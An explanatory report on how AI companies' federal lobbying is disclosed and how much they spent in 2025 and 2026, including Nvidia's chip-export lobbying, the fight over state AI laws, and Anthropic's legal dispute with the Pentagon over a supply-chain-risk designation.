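# AI companies' record federal lobbying in 2026

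## How federal lobbying is reported and what the figures count

In July 2026, OpenAI, which makes ChatGPT, and Anthropic, which makes Claude, each disclosed its highest quarterly spending on federal lobbying to date. Anthropic spent $1.97 million between April and June, according to *Lobbying Disclosures Reveal Big Tech Spends More Than $230,000 per Day* (2026), an analysis by Issue One, a group that campaigns for political reform. OpenAI spent $1.2 million, Axios reported in *Anthropic ramps up lobbying spending amid AI policy fights* (2026).

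Both numbers come from forms that the companies fill in themselves under the Lobbying Disclosure Act of 1995. The Act aims to make lobbying public and does not limit it. Anyone who lobbies Congress or the executive branch for pay must register and then file a quarterly report (Form LD-2) that gives a total in dollars, the subjects, the lobbyists' names and the bodies they contacted. The Clerk of the House and the Secretary of the Senate receive the forms and publish non-binding guidance on them. They cannot enforce the Act, which is the job of the US Attorney's Office for the District of Columbia.

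### Who must register, and when reports are due

What gets reported depends on who counts as a lobbyist. Under the Clerk of the House's *Lobbying Disclosure Act Guidance* (2025), a lobbyist is someone who is paid to work for a client, makes more than one lobbying contact, and spends at least 20 percent of their time for that client on lobbying over any three-month period. A lobbying contact is a spoken or written communication about policy with a "covered" official. Covered officials include members of Congress and their staff, the president and vice president, everyone in the Executive Office of the President, senior political appointees in the departments, and generals and admirals. Most career civil servants, even senior ones, are not covered. Time spent preparing for a contact also counts as lobbying.

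This definition can exclude a good deal of lobbying. The guidance gives the example of a law firm with two lawyers on the same account. Lawyer A talks to officials but spends only 15 percent of her time for the client on lobbying. Lawyer B spends 25 percent but talks to no officials. Neither counts as a lobbyist, so the firm does not have to register, however much the client pays it.

Registration also depends on money thresholds. A company with in-house lobbyists must register if its lobbying expenses exceed, or are expected to exceed, $16,000 in a quarter. For an outside lobbying firm, the threshold is $3,500 in income from a given client. Both amounts took effect on January 1, 2025, and the next inflation adjustment is due on January 1, 2029, according to the Clerk of the House's *Notices and Announcements*. The thresholds matter to small start-ups but hardly at all to the large AI companies,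 because the salary of one full-time lobbyist would put an employer over $16,000.

Registration is due within 45 days of the effective date. Kountoupes Denham Carr & Reid's *Lobbying Registration* (2025) for Anthropic is typical. The Washington firm gave December 17, 2025 as the effective date and signed the form on January 16, 2026. It named four lobbyists, including a former chief of staff to the Republican representative Cathy McMorris Rodgers, and described the work as "Issues relating to safety, development and use of artificial intelligence."

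Quarterly reports are due 20 days after the quarter ends, or on the next working day if that date falls on a weekend or holiday. In 2026 the deadlines were January 20 (for the last quarter of 2025), April 20, July 20 and October 20, so news about lobbying totals clusters around four dates a year. The Clerk and the Secretary cannot grant extensions, but some companies file late anyway. TikTok's American joint venture had not filed by the morning of July 21, 2026. After it reported $740,000, Issue One raised its half-year total for eleven companies and trade groups from $41 million, the figure in *Big Tech Spends Millions to Buy Influence in Washington* (2026), to $41.8 million.

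The dollar amount on a report is a good-faith estimate, and the Act has no special rules on record keeping. A company may ask its staff what share of their time went to lobbying, or it may report the whole budget of its Washington office and add any lobbying expenses outside that budget. Companies round amounts of $5,000 or more to the nearest $10,000, so $5,700 becomes $10,000. For a company that reports $1.2 million, the latitude in estimating matters far more than the rounding.

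Once a company has registered, it must count the lobbying time of all its employees, whether or not they meet the 20 percent test, from the research assistant who drafts talking points to the chief executive who attends one meeting. It must also include overhead, payments to outside lobbying firms, and the part of its trade association dues that pays for lobbying.

### OpenAI's report for the last quarter of 2025

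OpenAI's *Lobbying Report* (2026) covers October to December 2025 and was signed on January 20, 2026, the day of the deadline. It lists OpenAI OpCo, LLC as both the registrant (line 1) and the client (line 7), because a company with its own lobbyists is its own client. An outside lobbying firm enters its income from the client on line 12, while an employer enters its lobbying expenses on line 13. OpenAI entered $890,000 in expenses.

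On line 14, an employer selects one of three accounting methods, which determines what its total includes. Method A uses the Act's definitions, which cover only federal lobbying. Methods B (for charities) and C (for businesses and trade associations) use the tax code's definitions, which also cover state lobbying and grassroots lobbying (urging the public to press officials) but cover fewer executive branch officials. A filer that chooses B or C may not subtract its state and grassroots spending and must use the same method for the whole calendar year. Two companies with identical operations in Washington could therefore report different totals, and the one using method C would tend to report more if it also lobbied state governments.

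The filer completes the rest of the form, lines 15 to 19, once for each general subject. OpenAI did so for three subjects.

| General issue code | Specific lobbying issues | Bodies contacted | Lobbyists |
|---|---|---|---|
| CPI (computer industry) | "Artificial intelligence, cloud computing and infrastructure, cybersecurity, copyright" | Senate, House, White House Office | Meghan Dorn, Justin Oswald, Chan Park, Matt Rimkunas |
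| CPT (copyright, patents, trademarks) | "Artificial intelligence, copyright" | Senate, House | Dorn, Rimkunas |
| SCI (science and technology) | "Artificial intelligence, cloud computing and infrastructure, cybersecurity, privacy" | Senate, House, White House Office, Commerce Department, Labor Department | Dorn, Oswald, Park, Rimkunas |

The entry for the computer industry describes three months of lobbying in eight words. It shows that OpenAI's lobbyists raised copyright with Congress, but not what they wanted done about it. "Infrastructure" could mean data centers, power lines or federal loans. The entry lists the Labor Department but no labor issue. The column for the lobbyists' former government posts is blank, but they may still have held such posts, because a filer has to list them only the first time a lobbyist appears for a client.

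OpenAI's report mentions no bill. The guidance requires a bill number whenever the lobbying concerns a bill. A number alone is not enough, because the entry must be adequate, "standing alone", to inform the public of the specific issue. OpenAI's wording might meet the requirement if its lobbyists discussed no particular bill during the quarter, but it falls short if they did.

Other companies write much more. Google's *Lobbying Report* (2026) for April to June 2026 has more than a dozen of these blocks and names over a hundred bills, including the Kids Online Safety Act, the Data Center Transparency Act and the GAIN AI Act. The list helps readers follow the company's interests, but the form has no box for a position, so it doesn't show which bills Google favored and which it opposed. It also lists a bill that took one phone call the same way as a bill that took the whole quarter.

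The Act does not require companies to divide their spending among blocks, and OpenAI's $890,000 covers all three of its blocks together. This matters little for a company that lobbies on little except AI. But Meta and Microsoft also lobby on privacy, tax and many other issues, so nobody outside those companies can tell how much of their spending went to AI.

### Why counts differ

Anyone who wants a figure for lobbying on AI specifically has to calculate it. For *AI Influence Spending Booms, Signaling Monumental Clashes Ahead*, Bloomberg Government searched the reports from 2019 to 2025 for a list of keywords and added up the income of the outside lobbying firms whose filings matched. The total for 2025 was almost $130 million, including a record $37.2 million in the fourth quarter.

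This count can include lobbying that had little to do with AI. Its keywords include "internet of things" and "smart glasses", and Bloomberg Government acknowledges that a filing may mention AI among several subjects when little of the money went to AI. The count also leaves out the reports that companies file on their own lobbying, so it includes only whatever part of OpenAI's $890,000 went to outside firms. This omission is why the American Society of Composers, Authors and Publishers can rank above Anthropic, even though Anthropic itself spent $3.1 million for the year, according to Axios.

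The series also has a break. Oprysko (2026), reporting in Bloomberg Law on a later Bloomberg Government analysis, gave more than $53 million for the first quarter of 2026, up 36 percent from a year earlier. That implies about $39 million for the first quarter of 2025, more than the supposed record of $37.2 million set at the end of that year. Either the method or the underlying data changed, so the two figures should not be treated as one trend.

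Adding up the companies' own reports avoids the keyword problem but risks double counting. An outside firm disclosed $45,000 of income from Google's lobbying subsidiary for the second quarter of 2026, according to a U.S. Senate filing record (2026). Google's own total should already include that money, so adding the two reports would count it twice. Trade association dues can also be counted twice. Issue One's $41.8 million total includes the associations TechNet and NetChoice as well as technology companies, so it double counts any dues those companies paid toward the associations' lobbying. The possible error is small here, since the two associations together reported only about $0.9 million in the half-year.

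A larger discrepancy in the July 2026 coverage comes from differences in what counts as one company. Axios reported that Google spent $3.57 million in the second quarter, while Issue One reported $5.3 million for its parent company, Alphabet, a difference of $1.73 million.

Most of the difference arises because subsidiaries file separately. The Act does not expressly provide for consolidated reports, and each legally separate subsidiary normally judges for itself whether it has to register. Google files through a subsidiary, Google Client Services LLC. Waymo, Alphabet's robotaxi company, files its own reports. It spent more than $1 million between April and June, more than double its spending a year earlier, according to Ars Technica's *Waymo doubles spending on lobbying in robotaxi battle with Uber* (2026). Legilist's *Waymo LLC*, a table of the company's filings, lists the year-earlier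 figure as $520,000, so the new one must be above $1.04 million. That leaves up to $0.7 million of the difference unexplained.

The first-quarter figures also leave a gap. Google Client Services reported $2.86 million (Quiver Quantitative, 2026) and Waymo reported $930,000, for a total of $3.79 million. Issue One's *Reeling From Major Lawsuit Losses, Big Tech Injects Huge Sums* (2026) put Alphabet at $4.1 million, about $310,000 more.

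| 2026 | Google | Waymo | Alphabet, as Issue One counts it | Unexplained |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| January to March | $2.86 million | $0.93 million | $4.1 million | about $0.3 million |
| April to June | $3.57 million | over $1.04 million | $5.3 million | up to $0.7 million |

Issue One does not break down its Alphabet figure by subsidiary, so it is unclear what makes up the remainder after Google and Waymo. Other subsidiaries are the most likely source. Wing Aviation, Alphabet's drone delivery company, also lobbies Congress, according to Congress.wiki's *Wing Aviation LLC*, though its share of the remainder is unknown. The total may also count fees reported by outside firms twice. Microsoft has a smaller gap, with $2.69 million in Axios' report and about $3 million in Issue One's. These gaps matter little when a comparison over time uses one source, but comparing Axios' figure for Google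 in one quarter with Issue One's figure for Alphabet in another could show a surge that did not happen.

### What the totals leave out

Since early 2020, Google's total has also left out the time that senior executives spend on lobbying, which most companies include. The watchdog group Tech Transparency Project found in *Google 'Shell Game' Shields Executive Lobbying from Public View* that Google moved its in-house lobbyists into a subsidiary, Google Client Services, early that year. Nobody left at the main company met the 20 percent test, so it no longer had to register, and its executives, who did not work for the subsidiary, no longer appeared in the reports. Bloomberg Law wrote in *Google Finds Workaround for Lobbying Rules That Omits Big Bosses* (2025) that the company's leaders had grown tired of ranking first among corporate lobbying spenders.

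The sums could be large. Google reported paying its chief executive, Sundar Pichai, nearly $226 million for 2022, and the Tech Transparency Project calculated that one week of his lobbying that year would have added at least $4.3 million, more than Google's reported total for the second quarter of 2026. Google declined to give a figure for how much lobbying its executives did, so the actual amount is unknown. The change also explains less of the earlier decline than the group suggests. Google's reported spending fell from $21.2 million in 2018 to $7.5 million in 2020, but more than two thirds of that fall came in 2019, before the subsidiary existed.

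Google called the move "a technical change" that complies with the law and matches how other companies report. William Luneburg, a law professor who co-edited a standard manual on lobbying law, told the Tech Transparency Project that the Act does not permit it, because the subsidiary lists itself as the client but lobbies only for Google. The guidance partly supports both positions. Separate subsidiaries assess their own duty to register, as Google's approach assumes, but the guidance also describes the policy of the Act as disclosure of the "real parties in interest", which favors Luneburg's reading.

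Other spending may influence policy but does not appear in federal lobbying reports because it is not lobbying as the Act defines it. TurbineOne, a company that makes AI for the military, pays the Washington firm Forbes Tate Partners for help with its AI messaging strategy. Bloomberg Government found that Forbes Tate was among the top 20 firms by AI lobbying revenue in 2025, but the firm has not registered to lobby for TurbineOne, so those fees are not reported. This does not suggest a breach, because a firm that advises a client on how to talk to policymakers but contacts no officials on its behalf does not have to register.

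The figures also exclude some direct dealings with officials. Answers to a subpoena don't count as lobbying contacts, and neither do technical exchanges that an existing federal contract requires, but a pitch for a new contract does count. The contract exception may cover a fair amount of the daily conversation between federal agencies and an AI company that sells them its models.

A company's reported lobbying total can leave out the advertising costs of a campaign. The Clerk of the House gives the example of a company that wants a road built and hires one firm to help with its lobbying plan and another to place advertisements urging citizens to contact their representatives. The company's total includes the cost of producing the plan but, at least under method A, not the media fees.

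State and local lobbying has its own rules and registers. Waymo hired a former council member's firm and the lobbyist Janene Jackson, on retainers of $10,000 a month each, to seek permission to run robotaxis in the District of Columbia, according to disclosure filings reported in Axios's *Scoop* (2026). Under the Act's definitions, such payments don't count toward federal totals.

Grants to think tanks, universities and advocacy groups are even harder to trace. Google publishes a yearly list of the politically engaged groups that receive the most from its US policy team. That list, *Trade Associations and Membership Organizations* (2025), includes the AI Infrastructure Coalition, the Abundance Institute, Access Now and Georgetown University. Google's lobbying total should include the share of its trade association dues that goes to lobbying, but it would normally exclude a grant for research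 or a conference.

Election money is reported separately from lobbying expenses. Companies and lobbyists registered under the Act disclose their contributions to federal candidates and parties twice a year on Form LD-203. Super PACs, which may spend without limit on elections, report to the Federal Election Commission.

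## From the first AI lobbyists to a record year, 2023 to 2025

When OpenAI released ChatGPT in November 2022, neither it nor Anthropic had a registered federal lobbyist. Anthropic was the first to hire any, taking on two outside firms, Aquia Group and Tower 19, in January 2023, according to Oprysko (2024), in *Anthropic adds first in-house lobbyist*. By Oprysko's count, it paid them $280,000 that year. The real sum may be smaller, because Tower 19 listed its client as Aquia, acting on behalf of Anthropic, so both firms may have reported some of the same money as income. The Washington Examiner's *AI giant's lobbyist spending exploded as it clashed with Trump administration* puts the 2023 figure at $210,000.

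In the spring of 2023, before OpenAI had lobbyists, the law firm DLA Piper prepared OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, for a Senate hearing, as Oprysko (2023) reported in *OpenAI registers to lobby*. Testimony to a committee is not a lobbying contact under the Act, and DLA Piper's disclosed lobbying for OpenAI began on October 2. One of the firm's two lobbyists on the account, Tony Samp, had been the founding director of the Senate's AI working group. OpenAI's first in-house lobbyist, Chan Park, started on October 3. Park had lobbied for Microsoft and before that had worked for the Senate Judiciary Committee, one of whose subcommittees held Altman's hearing.

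A third team followed within weeks. Akin Gump's registration for OpenAI took effect on November 21, 2023, four days after the company's board fired Altman, who soon returned. The registration listed Reginald Babin, who until 2022 had been chief counsel to Chuck Schumer, then the Senate majority leader, and Casey Higgins, a former aide to the Republican House speaker Paul Ryan.

Anthropic waited longer to lobby under its own name. Its registration took effect on March 19, 2024, and listed one lobbyist, Rachel Appleton, a former Senate Judiciary Committee counsel. The form listed her subject as "Artificial intelligence policy".

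### What the two companies reported

The table gives each company's own quarterly totals, including later amendments.

| Quarter | OpenAI | Anthropic |
|---|---|---|
| October to December 2023 | $260,000 | no report of its own |
| January to March 2024 | $340,000 | $100,000 |
| April to June 2024 | $480,000 | $150,000 |
| July to September 2024 | $430,000 | $220,000 |
| October to December 2024 | $510,000 | $250,000 |
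| **2024** | **$1.76 million** | **$720,000** |
| January to March 2025 | $560,000 | $360,000 |
| April to June 2025 | $620,000 | $920,000 |
| July to September 2025 | $920,000 | $1.01 million |
| October to December 2025 | $890,000 | $840,000 |
| **2025** | **$2.99 million** | **$3.13 million** |

Anthropic's column comes from Legilist's table of the company's filings, and the 2025 total agrees with the $3.1 million that Axios reported. Anthropic first reported $910,000 for the second quarter of 2025, then raised the figure to $920,000.

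Only the last figure in OpenAI's column comes from the company's own filing. Axios (2025) and the lobbying tracker Legis1 give the other three for 2025. The 2023 and 2024 figures come from Ithildin's *OpenAI*, an anonymous web page that would be weak evidence alone, but its numbers are consistent with two other sources. All nine quarters add up to $5.01 million, the total that the Revolving Door Project, a watchdog group, gives for 2023 to 2025. Minkin's *As Washington Debates Major Tech and AI Policy Changes*, an analysis for Issue One, found that OpenAI's spending rose 44 percent between the first half of 2024 and the first half of 2025, which matches the rise from $820,000 to $1.18 million in the table.

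Some press reports give much higher numbers. The Financial Times counted $1.8 million for OpenAI in the first half of 2025, according to PYMNTS's *AI Regulations Bring Deluge of Lobbying Efforts to DC*. The Washington Examiner counted just over $5.1 million for Anthropic since 2023, although the company's own reports for 2024 and 2025 come to $3.85 million. The most likely cause is double counting. The Examiner also lists about $1.2 million in fees to outside firms, and adding those to $3.85 million gives roughly its total.

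Anthropic passed OpenAI in the second quarter of 2025, when Anthropic's lobbying spending rose by more than 150 percent in three months. Over the full year, Anthropic spent only $140,000 more than OpenAI, which outspent it again in the last quarter.

### Lobbying a Republican government

Both companies changed their lobbying teams for Donald Trump's second term. OpenAI hired Miller Strategies, whose founder, Jeff Miller, is a major Republican fundraiser, from November 11, 2024, six days after the election. By the end of 2025 OpenAI had paid the firm $680,000, according to the Revolving Door Project, more than it paid Akin Gump ($640,000) or DLA Piper ($590,000) over two full years. Its fees to all outside firms came to about $2.05 million, roughly two fifths of the lobbying spending it reported.

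In March 2025 OpenAI's policy chief, Chris Lehane, took a list of priorities to the White House. According to the Revolving Door Project, citing Axios, they were preemption of state AI rules (federal law overriding state law), "balanced" export controls, freedom for AI to learn from copyrighted material, investment in infrastructure, and government use of AI. The list is much more detailed than OpenAI's quarterly lobbying reports.

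Anthropic's reports are more informative. Its amended report for April to June 2025 lists the AI provisions of the One Big Beautiful Bill Act, the president's tax and spending bill, and the Artificial Intelligence Diffusion Rule, a Biden-era regulation on chip exports. The next report adds four of Trump's executive orders, including one to speed up federal permits for data centers and one against "woke AI" in government. It also adds the Energy and Interior Departments to the government bodies the company contacted.

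The companies were selling to the government as well as lobbying it. OpenAI won a Pentagon contract worth up to $200 million in June 2025, and Anthropic reached an agreement with the same maximum value in July. PYMNTS reported that Samp, who was still lobbying for OpenAI, told the Financial Times that the government was "a gigantic potential customer" and "a public validator of new technology approaches".

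Executives did some of the persuading themselves. In September 2025, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, and its co-founder Jack Clark arranged a week of events and meetings in Washington, including with congressional leaders and committee heads. Clark told Axios (*Inside Anthropic's D.C. blitz*, 2025) that the company's $5 billion in annualized revenue was "small potatoes" compared with what was coming within a year, and that policymakers should prepare for AI on a far larger scale.

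### AI lobbying as a whole

OpenAI and Anthropic accounted for a small part of the lobbying on AI. Outside firms earned almost $130 million from AI-related work in 2025, by Bloomberg Government's count, including $37.2 million in the fourth quarter, 38 percent more than a year earlier. They had earned almost $420 million since 2019, almost $300 million of it since the start of 2023, so they earned more in 2025 than from 2019 through 2022 combined.

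Microsoft, Meta and Google spent the most. The venture capital firm Andreessen Horowitz, a large investor in AI start-ups, paid outside lobbyists $1 million, more than three times what it paid in 2024. BGR Group, a lobbying firm with ties to the Trump administration, doubled its AI-related income. Its clients included Andreessen Horowitz and the chipmaker Nvidia.

Critics of AI companies and groups competing with them for profits were also hiring lobbyists. The Recording Industry Association of America, which wants AI companies to respect music copyrights, spent $1.9 million on lobbying in the second quarter of 2025, according to Axios, while OpenAI and Anthropic together reported $1.54 million. The association's chairman, Mitch Glazier, told Bloomberg Government that he had seen "a grand evolution within the administration" on copyright between May and December.

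Total federal lobbying also reached a record in 2025, which probably inflated the AI figure, since the keyword count includes filings that mention AI only in passing. According to Public Citizen's *Generative Influence*, more than 3,500 people, a quarter of all federal lobbyists, reported work on AI at least once in 2025, up nearly 170 percent over three years. This count has the same weakness, since it could include a hospital chain's lobbyist who had a single meeting about AI.

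The Financial Times found more than 500 organizations lobbying on AI in the first half of 2025, almost double the number in 2023 but about the same as in the first half of 2024. If both counts are roughly right, the rush of newcomers came before Trump took office, and much of the later growth in spending came from existing clients paying more.

*Big AI Spends Big On Lobbying*, an article from the education company DeepLearning.AI, reports lobbying totals for the five larger companies, which provide a comparison for the two AI developers' spending.

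| Company | 2025 | Compared with 2024 |
|---|---|---|
| Meta | $26.29 million | higher |
| Amazon | $17.89 million | slightly lower |
| Alphabet | $13.10 million | higher |
| Microsoft | $9.36 million | slightly lower |
| Nvidia | $4.9 million | up from $640,000 |
| Anthropic | $3.13 million | up from $720,000 |
| OpenAI | $2.99 million | up from $1.76 million |

Meta spent more on lobbying than any other company in any industry, and over four times as much as OpenAI and Anthropic combined. Spending grew quickly only among the smaller spenders, and Nvidia's grew fastest.

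### Nvidia and chip sales to China

Nvidia designs most of the chips that companies use to train and run AI models. For years federal export controls had kept its most advanced chips out of China. *Big AI Spends Big On Lobbying* puts the company's lost sales at an estimated $50 billion, and $4.9 million is about a hundredth of one percent of that.

Nvidia had also started from a very low base. In the second quarter of 2025 it spent $620,000 on lobbying, while AMD, a much smaller rival, spent $1.1 million. Part of Nvidia's rise was therefore catching up with other chipmakers' spending, but export policy was the pressing issue. In its record third quarter, Nvidia lobbied on semiconductor trade and "export control reform", along with energy, quantum computing and other subjects, according to Axios' *Meta tops spending again as AI lobbying heats up*.

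The order of events makes it hard to treat the money as the cause of what followed:

| 2025 | Nvidia's lobbying | Policy on chip sales to China |
|---|---|---|
| January to March | $940,000 | Ban on the most advanced chips in force |
| April to June | $620,000 | No relaxation yet |
| July to September | $1.9 million | Trump relaxes the ban in July |
| October to December | about $1.4 million (the remainder of the year's total) | Trump approves further sales in December |

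The president eased the ban in July, right after the quarter in which Nvidia spent the least on lobbying that year. The company then tripled its spending. Money spent from August on came too late to influence the July decision, though it may have helped to defend it against critics. John Moolenaar, the Republican chair of the House select committee on China, wrote to the commerce secretary in July to object to sales of the H20, a chip that Nvidia had made for the Chinese market.

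The GAIN AI Act, a Senate bill, would have required American chipmakers to offer their products to American buyers before foreign ones. Its sponsors proposed it as an amendment to the annual defense bill, and Anthropic reported lobbying on "all provisions" of the act in the third quarter. The act had not become law by mid-2026.

Sources differ on how far the December decision went. *Big AI Spends Big On Lobbying* describes the ban as lifted, while Bloomberg Government says only that the administration approved the sale of "sophisticated AI chips" to China.

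Nvidia's chief executive, Jensen Huang, met Trump several times during the year. Those meetings were more likely to influence the president than the company's lobbying spending was, but nobody outside the White House can say what they changed. The administration had its own reasons to want American chips sold abroad, and one of its July executive orders promoted exports of American AI technology.

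### The fight over state AI laws

The other large fight of 2025, over state AI laws, split the AI companies. Republicans put a provision into the One Big Beautiful Bill Act to stop states from regulating AI for ten years. In the version that Minkin describes, a state that kept its AI rules would lose federal broadband money. Tying the ban to money suited a budget reconciliation bill, which can pass the Senate by a simple majority but has to deal with federal spending or revenue.

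OpenAI and Google pushed for the moratorium, according to the Washington Examiner, arguing that a patchwork of state laws would create legal uncertainty and stifle innovation. Meta and Andreessen Horowitz made the same complaint. Anthropic opposed the moratorium, arguing that the need for rules was too urgent to wait for Congress to write them.

The fight peaked in the second quarter of 2025, when Anthropic's spending jumped from $360,000 to $920,000, while OpenAI's rose only from $560,000 to $620,000. Anthropic's report for the quarter lists the bill's AI provisions first and export controls next, so the fight may explain only part of the jump.

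On July 1 the Senate voted 99 to 1 to strike the provision. Google and OpenAI lost, though together they had spent about four times as much as Anthropic on lobbying that quarter, across all subjects. Minkin credits civil society groups and key lawmakers with the result, and presents the provision as the moment when the technology industry "tried to cash in on years of lobbying". Both claims can be true, since it took influence to get a ten-year ban into the president's main bill. The vote suggests that this influence did not reach far among senators once they had to vote on the ban by itself.

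The idea came back later in July, when Trump was preparing orders to keep federal AI funds from states with restrictive AI laws, according to Minkin. Late in the year, Republican leaders considered adding a ban on state AI rules to the annual defense bill but left it out. Meanwhile, states kept legislating. California's governor signed a law in September that requires large AI developers to publish safety frameworks and report serious incidents, and New York's governor signed a similar one in December, according to the Revolving Door Project.

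In October, Clark called AI "a real and mysterious creature, not a simple and predictable machine" in an essay. David Sacks, a venture capitalist who was then the White House's adviser on AI and cryptocurrency, replied that Anthropic was running "a sophisticated regulatory capture strategy based on fear-mongering" and blamed it for the wave of state laws. Regulatory capture happens when rules are shaped to suit the companies they govern.

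Sacks also accused Anthropic of hiring liberal staff to "lobby for the old Biden AI agenda". Some of its employees, including Appleton, had worked for Democrats. But the other three in-house lobbyists listed on its reports for mid-2025 had worked for Republicans in Congress or the White House.

Contrary to the Examiner's headline, Anthropic's reported spending fell during this clash, from $1.01 million in the third quarter to $840,000 in the fourth. But the company also took on two more firms, Fierce Government Relations from November 1 and Kountoupes Denham Carr & Reid from December 17, too late for either to affect the 2025 total much.

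In December Trump signed an executive order that told federal agencies to challenge "burdensome" state AI laws. OpenAI had asked the administration for preemption in March, and the Revolving Door Project sets the request and the order side by side. The timing may suggest that OpenAI influenced the order, but Sacks and other officials held the same view independently. The order gave the companies less than they had asked for, because a president can direct agencies to sue a state or withhold some funds but cannot strike down a state law by order. A single national rule still depended on Congress, where preemption bills returned in 2026.

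## January to March 2026: Anthropic's dispute with the Pentagon

Anthropic began 2026 in a contract dispute with the Defense Department, which the Trump administration calls the Department of War. By the end of March, the president had ordered every federal agency to stop using Claude, and Anthropic had challenged the government in two courts. The company had also spent $1.56 million on lobbying since January, more than in any previous quarter.

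### The two barred uses

Judge Rita Lin of the U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California, who heard one of the cases, set out the undisputed facts in her *Order on Cross Motions for Summary Judgment* (2026). Defense and intelligence agencies had used Claude since 2024, on looser terms than commercial customers. The terms allowed offensive cyber operations and the analysis of foreign intelligence but barred the mass surveillance of Americans and lethal autonomous warfare. Anthropic couldn't see how the department used Claude and had no technical means of enforcing these limits.

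The department had accepted both limits for some time, and it gave Anthropic a Top Secret facility clearance while they were in force, after 18 months of vetting. In the fall of 2025, during talks about adding Claude to GenAI.mil, a department AI platform, the department asked Anthropic to allow "all lawful uses" instead. Anthropic gave up most of its other restrictions but kept those two. On January 9, 2026, Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth ordered officials to include "any lawful use" wording in every contract for AI services.

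Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, argued the point by email with Emil Michael, the under secretary for research and engineering. Anthropic believed that Claude was not reliable enough for lethal autonomous warfare. On surveillance, it argued that a promise to stay within the law was not enough, because existing law was not written to address what AI makes possible. Amodei repeatedly offered to help the department move to another supplier.

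Hegseth argued that the department should decide how it used Claude. At a meeting on February 24, he praised Claude's "exquisite capabilities" and called Anthropic's concerns "understandable", but said that other vendors had never raised them and would never hold a veto over the department. He gave Anthropic until 5 p.m. on February 27 to agree. If it refused, he would designate it a supply chain risk and cut it off from the department's partners and other agencies, or he might use the Defense Production Act to force it to supply Claude without the restrictions. Lin later pointed out that the first threat treated Anthropic as a danger to national security, while the second treated it as essential.

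Amodei refused in a public statement on February 26. The next afternoon, President Trump ordered all federal agencies to stop using Anthropic's technology immediately, but gave the Pentagon and some other agencies six months to phase it out. About an hour later, Hegseth announced that no company doing business with the military could do any business with Anthropic. Within a week, agencies including the Treasury, the Department of Veterans Affairs and the Office of Personnel Management had cut off access to Claude.

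### What "supply chain risk" means

Hegseth made the formal determination on March 3, and Anthropic received notice the next day. The determination rested on two laws with similar wording, and Anthropic had to challenge each in a different court.

| | Section 3252 of Title 10 | Federal Acquisition Supply Chain Security Act of 2018 |
|---|---|---|
| Source of the risk | "an adversary" | "any person" |
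| Conduct covered | Sabotage, malicious functions, or acts that "otherwise subvert" a system | Sabotage, malicious functions, data extraction, or acts that "otherwise manipulate" a system |
| Court | Federal district court in Northern California | Federal appeals court in Washington (the D.C. Circuit) |
| Ruling | Designation unlawful, August 27, 2026 | Exclusion lawful, September 25, 2026 |

Congress wrote the older provision in 2010, out of concern that a global technology industry left military systems open to attack. It lets the secretary keep a supplier out of national security systems, but the secretary cannot use it to stop other agencies from using that supplier or to forbid defense contractors to deal with it on unrelated work. As of September 2026, Anthropic was the only American company to have received the designation, according to Clearinghouse's *Anthropic PBC v. U.S. Department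 of War*, a summary of the California case.

Michael gave the department's reasons in a four-page memo dated March 2. He wrote that Anthropic could try to disable Claude or change its behavior during a military operation. He said the risk grew during the negotiations, as Anthropic insisted on terms stricter than the law, asked for "an approval role in the operational decision chain", and became hostile in the press.

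Michael also objected that an Anthropic executive had questioned a contractor about Claude's use in a military operation. Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Loses D.C. Circuit Case Over Claude Supply Label* (2026) connects this to press reports that Anthropic had raised concerns with the contractor Palantir. The reports were about the January 3 operation to capture Venezuela's president, Nicolás Maduro. Anthropic suggested that the episode was a misunderstanding, and Amodei told the department before the ban that the company had no objection to Claude's use in the operation.

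The memo's technical claims proved weak. Anthropic presented unrebutted evidence that it cannot access, alter or shut down a model once the department has deployed it. Michael later explained that the "approval role" referred to Anthropic's offer to consider exceptions to its limits if the department called in real time. On March 4, the day after the determination, Michael emailed Amodei about the latest contract draft: "I think we are very close here."

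Joel Thayer of the America First Policy Institute, a think tank that supports Trump's agenda, made a narrower argument for the Pentagon that does not depend on sabotage. He argued that a vendor creates "operational uncertainty" when it reserves control over lawful military uses of a mission-critical product. Thayer (2026), in *AFPI Responds to Federal Court's Ruling*, accepted that a company may criticize the government and decline its business. His argument is a good reason to switch suppliers, which Anthropic had offered to make easier, but a weaker justification for Hegseth's attempt to stop military contractors from dealing with the company at all.

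### Two courts disagree

Anthropic filed both cases on March 9. Lin granted a preliminary injunction on March 26. On April 8, the D.C. Circuit refused to suspend the designation under the 2018 law, because it did not want to manage the military's supply of AI "during an active military conflict", according to Clearinghouse's *Anthropic PBC v. United States Department of War*.

In her final ruling on August 27, Lin found that the government had unlawfully retaliated against Anthropic for its public criticism, had denied it due process, and had no basis for treating it as a saboteur. She noted that agencies were still discussing work with Anthropic on Mythos, a new model the company was offering for defensive cybersecurity. The department remained free to choose another AI vendor. A week later, Michael insisted that Anthropic was "still a designated Supply Chain Risk", according to the Washington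 Examiner's *Pentagon confirms Anthropic remains a 'supply chain risk' despite court ruling* (2026). His claim had some basis, because the case before Lin did not cover the designation under the 2018 law.

The D.C. Circuit upheld that designation two to one on September 25. Judge Gregory Katsas wrote that the law "turns on what Anthropic does, not why Anthropic does it." He accepted that Anthropic's intentions might be noble, but reasoned that the company shapes Claude's behavior each time it trains a new version, and that the department could not keep using an old version forever. Judge Karen Henderson dissented. She read the law as aimed at subversion by deceptive means, and warned that whoever replaced Anthropic would have to accept the secretary's demands or risk the same label. The Computer & Communications Industry Association, a trade group that had filed a brief for Anthropic, made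 a similar complaint in *D.C. Circuit's Anthropic Decision Expands the Range of Activities* (2026).

The two rulings are compatible on the meaning of "supply chain risk", since the D.C. Circuit had "no quarrel" with Lin's reading of the narrower law. They conflict on the government's motive, because Lin found that the government punished Anthropic for its speech, while the D.C. Circuit found that the department excluded the company for refusing a contract term.

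On October 13, Anthropic asked the full D.C. Circuit to rehear the case, arguing that the decision gives the secretary "virtually unchecked power" over contractors, according to Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Seeks D.C. Circuit Rehearing on Pentagon Label* (2026). The court had not decided by November 20, when Morse predicted in *The D.C. Circuit Curbed Pro-executive Panels Before. Is Anthropic's Case Next?* (2026) that it would probably grant the request. The government's appeal in the California case was also still pending in October.

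### Anthropic's first-quarter filing

Anthropic filed its lobbying report for January to March on the evening of April 20, the day it was due. The report lists $1.56 million in lobbying expenses (Anthropic, 2026), calculated under method A, which counts only federal lobbying as defined by the Lobbying Disclosure Act. The total should not include the cost of the lawsuits, since arguing a case in court is not lobbying under the Act.

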